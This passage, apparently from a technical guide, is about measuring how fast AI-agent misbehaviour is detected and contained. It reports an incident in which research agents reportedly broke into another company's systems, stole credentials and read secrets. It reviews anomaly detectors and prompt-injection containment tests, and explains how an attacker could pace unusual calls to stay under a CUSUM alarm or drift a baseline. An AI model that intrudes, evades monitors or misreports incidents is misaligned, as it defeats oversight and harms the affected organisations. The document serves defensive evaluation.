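The two companies' reports also seem to disagree about when the same event happened. According to Hugging Face's reconstruction, the agents were running commands with full control of an outside company's test machine from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's table lists the first confirmed access of that kind at 11:34. The companies probably worked from different logs. A difference of seven and a half hours matters little for an interval of 11 days, but it would make a time to detect of a few hours meaningless.

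#### From the alert to the last shutdown

OpenAI's time to contain the incident depends on which activity had to stop for it to count as contained. Staff began stopping the test runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July. In between, at 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read from a store of 956 passwords, keys and other secrets.

Shutting everything down took much longer. On 20 July OpenAI blocked the test from running at all, and according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, it also shut down the service that ran its training environments that day. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the specific model. Staff then found another version from the same family still running and shut it down on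 29 July, ten days after the alert. Anyone who reports a single time to contain should state whether it refers to one run, one kind of test or every copy of the model.

#### How fast the agents worked

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) counts 17,613 recovered actions over 107 hours and 46 minutes, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The agents therefore took an average of 2.7 actions a minute, or one every 22 seconds. noze gives daily totals, from which the rate for each day can be calculated.

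| Period | Actions | Average gap between actions | Actions in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July | 1,135 | 76 seconds | 24 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 11 seconds | 160 |
| Whole period | 17,613 | 22 seconds | 82 |

A delay of half an hour on 11 July therefore allowed nearly seven times as many actions as the same delay a day earlier. The agents took at most 12,699 actions during Hugging Face's delay of about two days, based on the total for 11 to 13 July. These totals combine the actions of many agents running at once, so they don't show how fast any one agent was. They also include only the actions investigators could recover.

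The number of actions doesn't measure harm either. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, and that the agent requested only a simulation whenever it sent a destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud systems. But on 10 July, when activity was low, agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and shared them with one another. A monitor that checked only for bursts of activity could have missed this discovery, which was the most useful of the week.

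### OpenAI's 30-minute targets

After the incident, OpenAI set two targets for its monitoring, which uses AI to read its models' written reasoning and their actions. The monitoring should notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity "is surfaced". The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

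Together, the targets allow up to an hour between surfacing and a pause. In an hour, the agents would take about 163 actions at the average rate in July, and about 320 at the rate on 11 July. For the alert of 19 July, the targets would have required a pause by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents got into the store of secrets. The second target would also have changed the default on 27 June, when the activity was real and staff let it continue.

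Both targets measure time from when the monitor flags something. They exclude the time between the start of the misbehaviour and the flag, so OpenAI could meet both targets every time and still fail to notice a misbehaving agent for a month. A company that adopts similar targets should report the share of alerts that met them and, separately, how long the misbehaviour went on before it was flagged, in cases where the company knows when it began.

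#### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach began at 04:38 on 11 July, the page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July. By then the agents could have been on the internet for over two days, but they had not yet found the 14 credentials. Pausing the agents quickly could well have prevented the intrusion.

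The technical report doesn't give a time for this hypothetical page or explain how OpenAI reached its conclusion. Outside investigators have not checked that conclusion. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and staff from the evaluation group METR visited OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour, but their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes.

OpenAI could test the claim by replaying the logs. It would freeze the current monitor, run it through the complete records from April to July in the order they were written, without giving it any later information, and publish the time of every page it sends to staff. The replay should include the ordinary tests and training from the same months, because a monitor that paged staff fifty times a day would also have paged them before the breach. Weighing speed against false alarms is part of choosing a detector.

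Even if the replay succeeded, the expanded monitoring might miss new kinds of misbehaviour, because OpenAI built it after studying this incident. A better test would use misbehaviour planted in the models OpenAI uses now by people who have not seen how the monitor works. A monitor that reads reasoning could take longer to detect misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra reveals less in its reasoning.

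The claim also covers only the period until staff are paged. On 27 June, staff received an alert, understood much of it and let the run continue. Unannounced drills would show how often paged staff make the right decision and how long they take. In each drill, OpenAI could record the times of the page, the decision and the halt separately, as for a real incident.

### Failures with no alert at all

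Some agents fail for weeks while passing every automatic check. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent its user messages and daily summaries. Over eight weeks in spring 2026, Wu documented 22 failures that no automatic indicator showed.

The failures stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days. In the shortest, the agent wrote a note in what it treated as a scratch file, saying that its task was complete. The software used a file of that name as a control file, and the user's messages got no reply for 13 hours. In another incident, an error message ended up among the material for a summary, and the model turned it into a confident report about a crisis at Hugging Face that never happened.

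A person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the silent failures. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks, which kept passing during most of the incidents. Wu later discovered that 67 of the checks had been running empty code for months and so could never fail. An evaluator can guard against this by deliberately causing the fault that a check should catch and confirming that the check raises an alert.

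Wu estimates that detecting such failures took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing them, but the boundary between detection and repair is not always clear. The 60-day case was a backup that kept failing, and Wu's team spent several weeks of that time testing and rejecting six explanations, so part of the "silence" seems to have come after somebody had noticed. Recording when someone first looked at the failure separately from when someone correctly recognised it would show how much.

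The study also gives a reason to be careful with claims about what a new monitor would have caught. Wu examined 15 of the incidents and found that the checks already in place could not have fully caught the problem in any of them. Checks added afterwards would at least largely have blocked a repeat in 13. The gap is large, although the evidence comes from a single system and the people who ran it classified its failures themselves.

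Wu points out that failures nobody has yet found are missing from the study. The longest times are also limited, because the assistant had been running only since early March and no failure in the study could have lasted much longer than three months. A study of such a young system can't show whether some faults typically take a year to surface.

### Why the average detected case is misleading

Suppose an evaluator plants ten cases of misbehaviour and watches each for up to 48 hours. The monitor detects six of them, after 1, 2, 4, 6, 9 and 20 hours. One run ends after 5 hours without an alert, and the other three cases are still undetected at 48 hours.

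The six detected cases took an average of 7 hours to detect. This average leaves out the four cases the monitor missed, which were the hardest to detect. If an update made the monitor also miss the three slowest of the six, the average would fall to 2 hours and 20 minutes, even though the monitor would be much worse.

Counting each undetected case as detected when observation ended gives an average of 19.1 hours. That is better, but it is only a minimum, because those cases lasted longer. The median is easier to work with because, if all ten cases were watched for the full 48 hours, the evaluator would need to know only that the undetected ones lasted longer than the middle cases.

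The run that ended after 5 hours complicates this, because the monitor might have caught it at 6 hours or never. A survival curve can use such incomplete cases. It shows the share of cases still undetected at each time after onset. At every detection, the evaluator multiplies the current share by the fraction of cases under observation that the monitor did not detect at that moment:

S(t) = the product, over all detection times up to t, of (1 − d / n)

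Here n is the number of cases still undetected and under observation just before the detection, and d is the number detected at that time. This is the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

| Hours since onset | Cases under observation (n) | Detected (d) | Share still undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 58.3% |
| 9 | 5 | 1 | 46.7% |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 35% |

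Between 4 and 6 hours, n falls by two because the monitor detected one case and another run ended. The curve first drops below 50% at 9 hours, which is the estimated median. Among the detected cases alone, the median is 5 hours. After the bad update, the curve would never reach 50%, so the evaluator should report a median of more than 48 hours.

The curve also shows that an estimated 35% of cases are still undetected after two days, which no average would reveal. Because the estimate comes from only ten cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a tenth to two thirds.

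The method assumes that runs don't end early for reasons connected with how hard the misbehaviour is to detect. If an agent tends to finish quickly when it has hidden its misbehaviour well, the curve will make detection look faster than it is. In that case, the evaluator should keep observing after the run ends, since staff can still find the damage in the records.

#### Cases that never enter the data

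A survival curve can account for planted cases that go undetected, because the evaluator knows they exist, but it leaves out undetected cases in ordinary operation because nobody knows about them. Planted cases solve this problem if they resemble real misbehaviour. People can also read a random sample of old runs, including those with no alert. If they find eight runs with misbehaviour and the monitor had flagged two of them, it is catching roughly a quarter of what careful readers can find.

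For ordinary computer intrusions, security companies report "dwell time", the time an intruder spends in a system before detection. They too can measure it only for intrusions that somebody eventually found. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported a median of 11 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2024. The median was 10 days when the victim found the intruder and 26 days when an outsider told the victim.

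By that measure, Hugging Face did well to detect the agents in about two days. But according to OpenAI's report, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several of them. A company that expects attacks this fast can't use the median for ordinary intrusions as its target.

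## Setting detectors: speed against false alarms

A company can make almost any detector faster by setting it to raise alerts on weaker evidence, but this also produces more false alarms (alerts about acceptable behaviour). Staff may then have to check hundreds of false alarms before they reach a real one, and so may discover the problem later than they would have with a slower detector.

### What a detector watches

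An anomaly detector compares an agent's behaviour with a record of its normal behaviour, called a baseline, and flags large differences. Unlike a checker built on written rules, it can catch misbehaviour that nobody foresaw, but it also flags harmless behaviour that is unusual. Detectors differ mainly in the data they use.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) detects anomalous runs using the order of tool calls, which a company can log without seeing the agent's prompts. The software works out which tools follow which from normal runs of a simulated clinic assistant. A language model then summarises the conditions for each step, for example that knee pain leads to an orthopaedic referral. The software flags a new run if the calls come in an unfamiliar order, or if the order is familiar but makes no sense for the case, such as sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and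 throat clinic.

In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) combine resource use, such as running time and tokens consumed, with the meaning of the text the agents write. They recorded over 2,000 normal runs of each application and trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct each record. The network reconstructs familiar patterns well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unusual run.

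A detector can also look inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a detector that measures how much the model's internal state changes from each layer to the next. It uses 200 clean examples to establish the normal size of these changes, and can then flag a suspicious prompt before the model writes anything. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't use this method because it can't see the model's internal states.

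### Why normal is hard to define

A baseline works best when an agent does much the same thing each time. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents each run of a multi-agent system as a graph, with agents and tools as points and messages and calls as links. If the agents always act in a fixed order, a monitor can trace a deviation to one part of the sequence. In many systems, however, a coordinating agent decides during the run who does what, so the order varies and an unfamiliar one may be legitimate.

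*Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reports a survey by the security firm Abnormal AI in which 46% of security professionals said they could not establish safe baselines for agents. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about two in five respondents to the same survey rated their organisations very or extremely effective at establishing them. Both figures are self-assessments, and Abnormal AI sells behavioural monitoring. One security chief gave the example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. Staff may see network traffic from such an agent without being able to tell which agent produced it, and an agent created for one job has no history of its own against which to compare its behaviour.

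Some agents' normal work also looks like an attack. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) describes coding agents that open command lines, read stored passwords and download packages as part of legitimate jobs, just as an intruder would. Behaviour can also be odd without breaking any rule. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, gives the example of a user who asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time until it has listed the entire catalogue. The calls alone don't show whether this is a stocktake or data theft.

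Baselines also go out of date. Solomon and colleagues found that they usually had to retrain their detector after replacing a tool, but usually not after rewording a task in a way that kept its meaning similar. A company that changes its agents every week may never have a stable baseline.

### How the CUSUM score works

Suppose an agent's actions arrive one at a time, and at some unknown moment it begins to misbehave. Statisticians call the problem of noticing this quickly, without too many false alarms, quickest change detection. The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for industrial quality control. It keeps a running score:

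S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log(probability of action t if hijacked / probability of action t if normal))

The logarithm, called the log-likelihood ratio, is positive when the action is more typical of a hijacked agent and negative when it is more typical of a normal one. The score can't fall below zero, so a long spell of good behaviour doesn't delay a later alarm. The detector raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, h.

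Suppose 10% of the invoice assistant's calls are of an unusual kind during normal work, and 50% are when an attacker controls it. An unusual call adds log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 to the score, and any other call changes it by log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59. The score tends to fall back to zero during normal work, but rises by an average of 0.51 per call under attack. This average is the information per action, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats because the logarithms are natural.

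The threshold, h, determines how often false alarms occur. A new climb starts each time the score leaves zero. If the score reaches h, the actions in that climb are at least e^h times as probable for a hijacked agent as for a normal one. For a normal agent, at most one climb in e^h reaches h, and every climb takes at least one action, so the mean number of actions between false alarms is at least e^h.

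The delay follows from simple division. If the score has to reach h and rises by an average of D per action, it takes roughly h/D actions. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, derive this from a theorem about random sums and show that it becomes accurate as the threshold grows. With h = 9.2 and 0.5 nats per action:

- Actions between false alarms: at least e^9.2, or about 10,000
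- Average delay: 9.2 / 0.5, or about 18 actions

No method does better than CUSUM under these conditions. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts that Gary Lorden proposed in 1971 to compare detectors with the same minimum time between false alarms by their average delay in the worst case. Lorden proved that CUSUM becomes optimal as false alarms become very rare, and George Moustakides later proved that it is optimal even when they are not.

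### Where the theory fails for agents

This form of the theory assumes that actions are independent of each other, that the detector knows both sets of probabilities, and that misbehaviour continues once it has begun. Agents often break the first assumption. For example, an assistant that opens an invoice will usually look up the supplier next. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys extensions for dependent data and for changes that are only partly known or temporary, but these extensions still need a model of normal behaviour.

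A wrong baseline can invalidate the guarantee on false alarms. If unusual calls rise from 10% to 30% of normal work at the end of the month, the score will drift upwards without any attack, and the detector will raise a false alarm after fewer than 100 calls on average instead of 10,000.

An attacker who knows how the detector works can stay below the threshold. In the example above, three ordinary calls lower the score by 1.76, which more than cancels one unusual call. If the attacker has the assistant make three ordinary calls after each unusual one, the score never exceeds 1.61 and never triggers an alarm, even though a quarter of the calls are unusual. If the company regularly updates its baseline from recent runs, the attacker can also gradually raise the share of unusual calls until the detector classifies them as normal.

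A short attack may end before the score has time to rise. For irreversible transfers, the company needs to judge each action separately. The Shewhart chart, an older method from quality control, does this by comparing only the evidence from the latest observation with a threshold. Xie and colleagues note that, for a given rate of false alarms, this method gives the best chance of catching a change the moment it happens. The chart is slower than CUSUM to detect small, lasting changes because it ignores earlier evidence.

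Which actions the detector scores also matters. On the Monday of the thefts, only six of the assistant's 240 calls were forbidden, so a detector that scored every call would have missed them among the ordinary ones. Suppose it had scored only payments, with the same 10% and 50% as the shares that go to unfamiliar accounts, and that no legitimate payments came between the thefts. It would have raised the alarm at the sixth theft, at 10:52, ten minutes after the bookkeeper did. If only 1% of normal payments went to unfamiliar accounts, each theft would have added 3.9 to the score, and the alarm would have come at the third theft, at 09:52.

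### Plotting delay against false alarms

An evaluator can show the whole trade-off by running a detector at many thresholds and plotting the delay at each one against the rate of false alarms. The lower the curve, the better the detector. For CUSUM, the two formulas give points such as these:

| Actions between false alarms | Threshold | Delay at 0.5 nats per action | Delay at 0.05 nats per action |
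|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 9 actions | 92 actions |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 14 actions | 138 actions |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 18 actions | 184 actions |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 23 actions | 230 actions |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds fewer than five actions to the detection delay when the misbehaviour is conspicuous, but 46 when it is subtle. Data that gives more information per action can therefore help much more than a better threshold.

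Real curves of detection speed against false alarms have to come from many runs, because a single run is little evidence of the average. Xie and colleagues illustrate CUSUM with a change too small to see in the data. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 observations after the change. With a threshold of 1, there was a false alarm at observation 112, long before the change at observation 500. In an example from Veeravalli and Banerjee, which uses another algorithm and threshold, a change of the same size took about 500 observations to detect.

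The curves of two detectors can cross, so which one is faster can depend on the false-alarm rate. A detector that checks single actions may be faster than one that accumulates a score if the company tolerates many false alarms, but slower if it tolerates few. The evaluator should therefore compare them at the rate the company can accept. As with any measure of time to detect, the calculation must include undetected cases.

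Papers on detectors more often report a different curve, which plots the share of bad runs caught against the share of good runs flagged. This curve doesn't show how long detection takes, so a detector that flags a theft on the first call can have the same curve as one that flags it an hour after the run ended.

### A million runs and ten hijackings

Suppose a provider's agents complete a million runs a day, and attackers hijack ten of them. A detector catches 90% of hijacked runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

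- True alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 = about 1,000
- Share of alerts that are real: 9 / 1,009 = 0.9%

A reviewer would have to open about 112 alerts to find one hijacking, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of runs correctly. The provider would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.001% for half the alerts to be real.

Detectors tested in laboratories are far from that. Solomon and colleagues report an average false-alarm rate of 26.7% and a catch rate of 76.8%. In its best result, TraceAegis caught 96.3% of abnormal runs, and 96.7% of its alerts were correct. These figures are consistent with a test that had equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs, which would put the false-alarm rate at about 3.3%.

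| Detector | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Same, with 0.001% false alarms | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| TraceAegis, best result | 9.6 | 33,000 | 0.03% |
| LumiMAS, average | 7.7 | 267,000 | 0.003% |

A provider could raise the thresholds and accept a lower catch rate, so the last two rows are not forecasts. Solomon and colleagues chose their threshold to give the best balance of missed and false alerts on data in which half the runs were abnormal. When only one run in 100,000 is abnormal, the best threshold is much stricter, and the published catch rate no longer applies.

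Real attacks are also rare among the alerts companies receive. The Hacker News describes about 73,000 alerts set off by employees' AI tools and agents across many companies. Analysts classed 94.1% as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks, such as a coding agent running with its permission safeguards off, and 0.02% as real attacks, which is about 15 attacks, or one in every 5,000 alerts. The alerts came mostly from general security software, and the count leaves out attacks that set off no alert. If genuine risks count as true alerts along with attacks, the share of true alerts rises to about one in 17. An evaluator should therefore decide what counts as a true alert before calculating the share.

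### When the queue causes most of the delay

If each alert takes ten minutes to review, the 1,009 daily alerts in the example take 168 hours, or the work of 21 people on eight-hour shifts. With fewer reviewers, the backlog grows every day. Ten people can review 480 alerts a day, so after five days 2,645 are waiting. A real alert at the back of that queue will wait another five and a half days, so it makes little difference whether the software took a second or an hour to raise it.

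Even when staff can keep up with alerts, queueing adds delay because alerts arrive at irregular times. With a single reviewer, the average wait is the average review time multiplied by b / (1 − b), where b is the share of the reviewer's time spent on alerts. This standard formula from queueing theory assumes that alerts arrive at random and that some take much longer to review than others.

The next table combines this formula with CUSUM. It assumes about 380 invoice assistants, each making a call every 27.5 seconds, as on the Monday of the thefts, for a total of 400,000 calls in an eight-hour day. It also assumes that misbehaviour gives 0.5 nats of evidence per call, that one person reviews the alerts, and that false alarms are as frequent as the guarantee allows.

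| Calls between false alarms | False alarms a day | Reviewer's time taken up | Detector's delay | Wait for the reviewer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 | 83% | 8.4 min | 50.0 min | 58.4 min |
| 20,000 | 20 | 42% | 9.1 min | 7.1 min | 16.2 min |
| 100,000 | 4 | 8% | 10.6 min | 0.9 min | 11.5 min |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4 | 1% | 12.7 min | 0.1 min | 12.8 min |

The most sensitive setting in the table takes the longest to get a person to look at an alert. With 8,000 calls between false alarms, there would be 50 false alarms a day, more than the reviewer can handle, so the wait would grow without limit. The best setting is near 100,000 calls. Beyond that, the extra delay in detection outweighs the time saved in the queue. A company with more reviewers or quicker reviews could use a lower threshold.

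Ten minutes per review may be optimistic. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* that investigating unusual agent activity can take hours. The article cites a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix, in which detection and response took an average of 15 hours.

A second detector can shorten the queue by checking the first one's alerts. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, as Pogorelec describes it, runs a lightweight statistical check over all traffic and sends only the unusual sessions to a language model. Suppose such a model dismissed 95% of the 1,000 false alerts and kept eight of the nine true ones. Staff would get 58 alerts a day, about one in seven of them real, but they would miss one more hijacking. LumiMAS also uses a language model as a second stage, which cut false alarms by about 60% on average. That would still leave over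 100,000 false alarms in a million runs. The evaluator needs to measure the catch rate again after the second stage, partly because the reviewing model may read the same injected text that hijacked the agent.

### What published detectors report about time

A paper may call a detector real-time when it has measured only how long each check takes. LumiMAS takes an average of 0.057 seconds to score a record, compared with 8.4 seconds for the fastest language-model judge it was tested against. Neither figure includes the time an agent spends misbehaving before the detector has enough data to notice. If a run lasts an hour and the detector scores the record at the end, a theft in the first minute goes unnoticed for at least 59 minutes.

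| Detector | Tested on | Caught | False alarms | Time measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | Clinic and purchasing agents | 96.3% in its best result | About 3.3% | None |
| LumiMAS | Applications with several agents | 76.8% on average | 26.7% on average | 0.057 seconds per check |
| Layer-by-layer detector | Single prompts | 100% of injections in plain text | 12–16%, on a separate test of backdoors | Decides before the model writes anything |
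| ProbGuard | Seven driving scenarios | All seven | None at its most lenient setting | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds of warning |

#### Accuracy on finished runs

To test TraceAegis, Liu, Ruan and colleagues built 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each of their two agents. The results depended heavily on the language model that checked the rules. TraceAegis caught 93.3% of the purchasing agent's abnormal runs with DeepSeek-V3, but only 71.3% with the smaller Gemma-3-27B. On a working system at a technology company, it caught 132 of 140 anomalies that a red team (staff who play the attacker) had planted in the order of calls. The paper calls this an accuracy of 94.3%, but it is a catch rate, which ignores false alarms, so a detector that flagged every run would have scored 100%.

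The results behind the LumiMAS average vary widely between attacks. The detector that combined resource use and text caught 94.2% of indirect prompt injections, with a false alarm rate of 6.0%. The injections in that test sent the agent round a series of web addresses to waste its resources, which clearly raises running time and token counts. An injection that caused one extra payment would affect those measures much less. When attackers had poisoned the agents' stored documents, the same detector caught 60.8% of bad runs and flagged 65.4% of good ones, slightly worse than guessing. A version that used only the text did better on that attack, catching 71.2% of bad runs and flagging 28.2% of good ones.

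He, Wu and colleagues tested SentinelAgent on an email assistant and on Microsoft's general-purpose system Magentic-One. SentinelAgent found unauthorised tool use and collusion between agents, but two case studies can't establish a catch rate or a false-alarm rate.

#### Decisions before the first word

Min and colleagues' detector comes closer to having a known detection time, because it flags an injection either when the model reads the text, before any harmful action, or not at all. It flagged every plain-text injection in the tests, but it caught between 43% and 100% of injected code in programming questions, depending on the model.

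The tests used single prompts, but an agent reads many. The target false alarm rate is 10% of clean prompts. If the detector made ten checks in each run and its errors were independent, it would wrongly interrupt 65% of clean runs (1 − 0.9^10). The detector slows the model by less than 0.1%, but that figure excludes the work these interruptions would cause.

#### Warning before a violation

Of these detectors, only ProbGuard, from Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), has a measured interval between a warning and a violation whose time is known. ProbGuard learns from past runs how likely one situation is to lead to another, and raises a warning when the estimated chance of staying safe falls below a threshold. Wang and colleagues subtracted the time of the warning from the time of the violation to get a lead time, which is a different quantity from the time to detect. A longer lead time is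 better.

In the driving simulator, warnings at the most lenient setting came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, with a median of 6.2 seconds across the seven scenarios. The 0.01-second warning counts as a successful prediction, although it is too short for a driver to use. At the strictest setting in the comparison, the longest lead time was 38.66 seconds and the median was 15.84 seconds. These lead times mean little without the false-alarm rate at the same setting, because a detector that sounded a warning as soon as the car started would have the longest lead time.

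The driving system was not a language model, and each scenario's baseline came from only 30 runs. ProbGuard also monitored a simulated household robot run by GPT-4o-mini. Warnings added to the model's instructions cut unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the robot completed 80% as many tasks as before. Each check took less than 50 milliseconds. These results show that warnings can arrive early enough to help, but neither test involved an attacker trying to avoid detection.

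### Planting misbehaviour at known times

To measure the true time to detect, an evaluator has to know when the misbehaviour began, and the surest way to know is to cause it. For the invoice assistant, the company could set up test accounts that look like a thief's and have the payment software log any payment to them without sending money.

The evaluator then chooses how to start the misbehaviour. Planting an injected email is realistic, but the assistant may ignore it, and then there is nothing to detect. Inserting the forbidden call directly, as *Bounded Agents* did, fixes when the misbehaviour starts. However, the text the assistant writes around the call will still describe ordinary work, so a detector that reads text may find the inserted call easier or harder to catch than a real hijacking. It makes sense to use both methods and report their results separately.

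The planted cases should start at random times, including nights and weekends, and be rare enough that reviewers don't come to expect them. Staff can know that tests will happen without knowing when. Some cases should make their anomalous calls in a burst, and others should spread them out among ordinary calls, because a detector that catches a burst in minutes may never catch a slow case. People who know how the detector works should design some of them.

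The company needs separate sets of normal runs to build the baseline, choose the threshold and count false alarms. If it used the same runs to choose the threshold and count false alarms, the false alarm rate would look too low. Somebody also has to read the alerts on supposedly normal runs, since a few may have caught real anomalies.

Measuring a very low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data. If a detector raises no false alarms in n normal runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. Each LumiMAS test set had 100 normal runs, so even a perfect result would have shown only that the rate was probably below 3%. To show a rate below 0.001%, the company would need 300,000 normal runs without a false alarm. Measuring the catch rate takes far fewer cases. If the detector finds 54 of 60 planted cases, the true rate is probably between 80% and 95% for misbehaviour of that kind.

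For each case, the evaluator records the same times as for a real incident. Replaying the logs in order shows when the software would have raised an alert at other thresholds, which gives the curve of delay against false alarms. The reviewers' work can't be replayed, because a different threshold would have given them a different queue of alerts. So the company has to run the test again at the threshold it intends to use, with its normal number of staff.

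## Measuring containment

On the Monday of the thefts, the off switch saved the last $33,600 of a possible $84,000. Payment software that checked the register would have saved all of it without anybody noticing a thing. Containment by design limits what an agent can reach or spend, whether or not anyone knows that something is wrong. Containment by response begins when somebody notices and stops the agent. A single figure for both can't tell a company whether it needs tighter limits or a faster alarm, so an evaluator should report two:

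- Containment by design is the share of the possible harm that the limits rule out.
- Containment by response is the share of the remaining possible harm that stopping the agent prevents.

On Monday, containment by design was 0% and containment by response was 40%.

An agent's blast radius is the most damage it can do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines this as everything one mistake or compromise can reach before a new authorisation is required. Giving the agent passwords, file permissions or network connections widens the blast radius, and a warning in its instructions does not reduce it.

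### From hijack to harm

An injected instruction causes harm only if it diverts the agent, the agent then attempts something harmful, and the attempt gets through:

chance of harm = chance of hijack × chance of a harmful attempt, given a hijack × chance that the attempt gets through

Suppose the invoice assistant reads 1,000 malicious invoices. The hidden text diverts it in 100 cases (10%), the assistant requests a payment to the thief in 60 of those (60%), and the payment software lets three of the 60 requests through (5%). The chance of harm is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.3% per invoice. A company that saw only the 0.3% might credit the model for the low rate, but without the software's check the rate would be 6%.

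Some tests already measure these steps separately. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) explains that WASP, a benchmark for web agents, has one score for attacks that divert the agent at any point and another for attacks that achieve their goal. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a study of the OpenClaw agent, first measures how often the agent accepts planted text into its files. The researchers then put the poisoned text there themselves and measure how often harmful action follows, which gives a good estimate of the second factor even when hijacks are rare.

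Multiplying factors from separate tests can understate the risk. If the last factor is measured on an even mix of harmful calls, the product will be too low for an attacker who chooses the calls that get through.

The evaluator also has to decide where harm begins. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) tested software that, before the agent reads any outside text, works out which tools a task should need, then checks every call against that plan. Shavit counts an attack as stopped if the software catches the first call that could do damage, such as sending a message. Looking up the user's own calendar doesn't count as damaging, because it harms nobody until the agent acts on what it finds.

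On logged AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o, one version of the software cut attack success from about 46% to 4.3% and blocked 8.8% of ordinary tasks. The 4.3% figure applies only if the software holds back every call it flags, while the 8.8% counts only outright blocks. Holding back flagged calls would interrupt 27.6% of ordinary tasks, or 21.1% if a second model reviewed the flags. Replayed logs also can't show whether the agent would have tried another route after being stopped. In a live trial with a current agent, no attack succeeded even without the software, so the trial couldn't measure whether the software reduces successful attacks.

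### Testing as if the agent were already hijacked

A model that refuses harmful requests can hide weaknesses in the software around it. *Parallax* (2026) describes a checking layer that sits between an agent and its tools. The developers first tested the layer with three models, but all three refused every harmful request whether the layer was on or off, so the test could not show what the layer contributed. They then left the model out, assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, and sent 280 harmful and 50 legitimate tool calls straight to the layer. They counted how many of the harmful calls it let through.

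| Setting | Harmful calls blocked | Legitimate calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 0 of 50 |
| Strictest | 280 of 280 (100%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

These results probably overstate how well the layer works. Early tests exposed gaps in its rules, which the developers closed before producing the final figures, so the figures partly reflect attacks they had already seen. Zero out of 50 is also compatible with a true rate of about 6%.

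*Names Are Not Objects* (2026), which tests limits on coding agents, also uses scripted requests, to measure enforcement failures separately from how reliably an injection works. *ceLLMate* (2025) uses 12 scripts that carry out WASP's attacker goals on the software platform GitLab. In *Bounded Agents*, the enforcement layer stopped every attempt to send data out across 609 AgentDojo cases, but 18 other attacks (3.0%) succeeded. Four of those attacks were able to delete files because the policy did not cover reading a file and then deleting it.

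A list of the harmful actions that still succeed is more useful than the percentage. An attacker who controls the agent can try one call after another, so a layer that blocks 277 of 280 calls still leaves three that work. Suppose the company adds checks to its payment software and runs this test on the invoice assistant:

| Harmful call | Result | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay an account that is not on the register | Blocked | – |
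| Pay $12,000 without approval | Blocked | – |
| Change an account on the register | Blocked | – |
| Pay a real supplier's invoice twice | Went through | Usually, by asking for the money back |
| Email the supplier list to an outsider | Went through | No |

The layer blocked three of the five calls, or 60%. The last two rows are much more useful to the company than that percentage, because they show that it should restrict outgoing email first.

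An agent can cause harm without making a forbidden call. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) found that enforcing the limits of each agent's task prevented the harm from crossing them. But an agent could still misreport the severity of its own incident, which sometimes hindered another agent. The researchers warn against treating a 0% crossing rate as full protection.

The test record should show how each attack failed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* distinguishes between the agent recognising an attack, the agent refusing an instruction, outside software denying an action, and the system recovering without loss. Only denial and recovery still count if the attacker controls the model. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) adds that evaluators should check whether the operator is told about a blocked attack, since the attacker can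 try again if the block goes unreported.

### CaMeL and Multi-CaMeL

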